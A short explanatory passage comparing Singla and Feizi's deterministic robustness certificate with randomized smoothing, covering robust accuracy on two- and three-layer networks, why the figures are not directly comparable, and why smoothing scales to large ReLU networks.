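Singla and Feizi compared the two kinds of certificate on small networks, and theirs gave higher robust accuracy than smoothing on those with two and three layers. They caution that the figures aren't directly comparable, because their certificate is deterministic while the one from smoothing has a small probability of being wrong. Smoothing scales better because it needs only the base classifier's predictions, so it works with large networks, including those with ReLUs.
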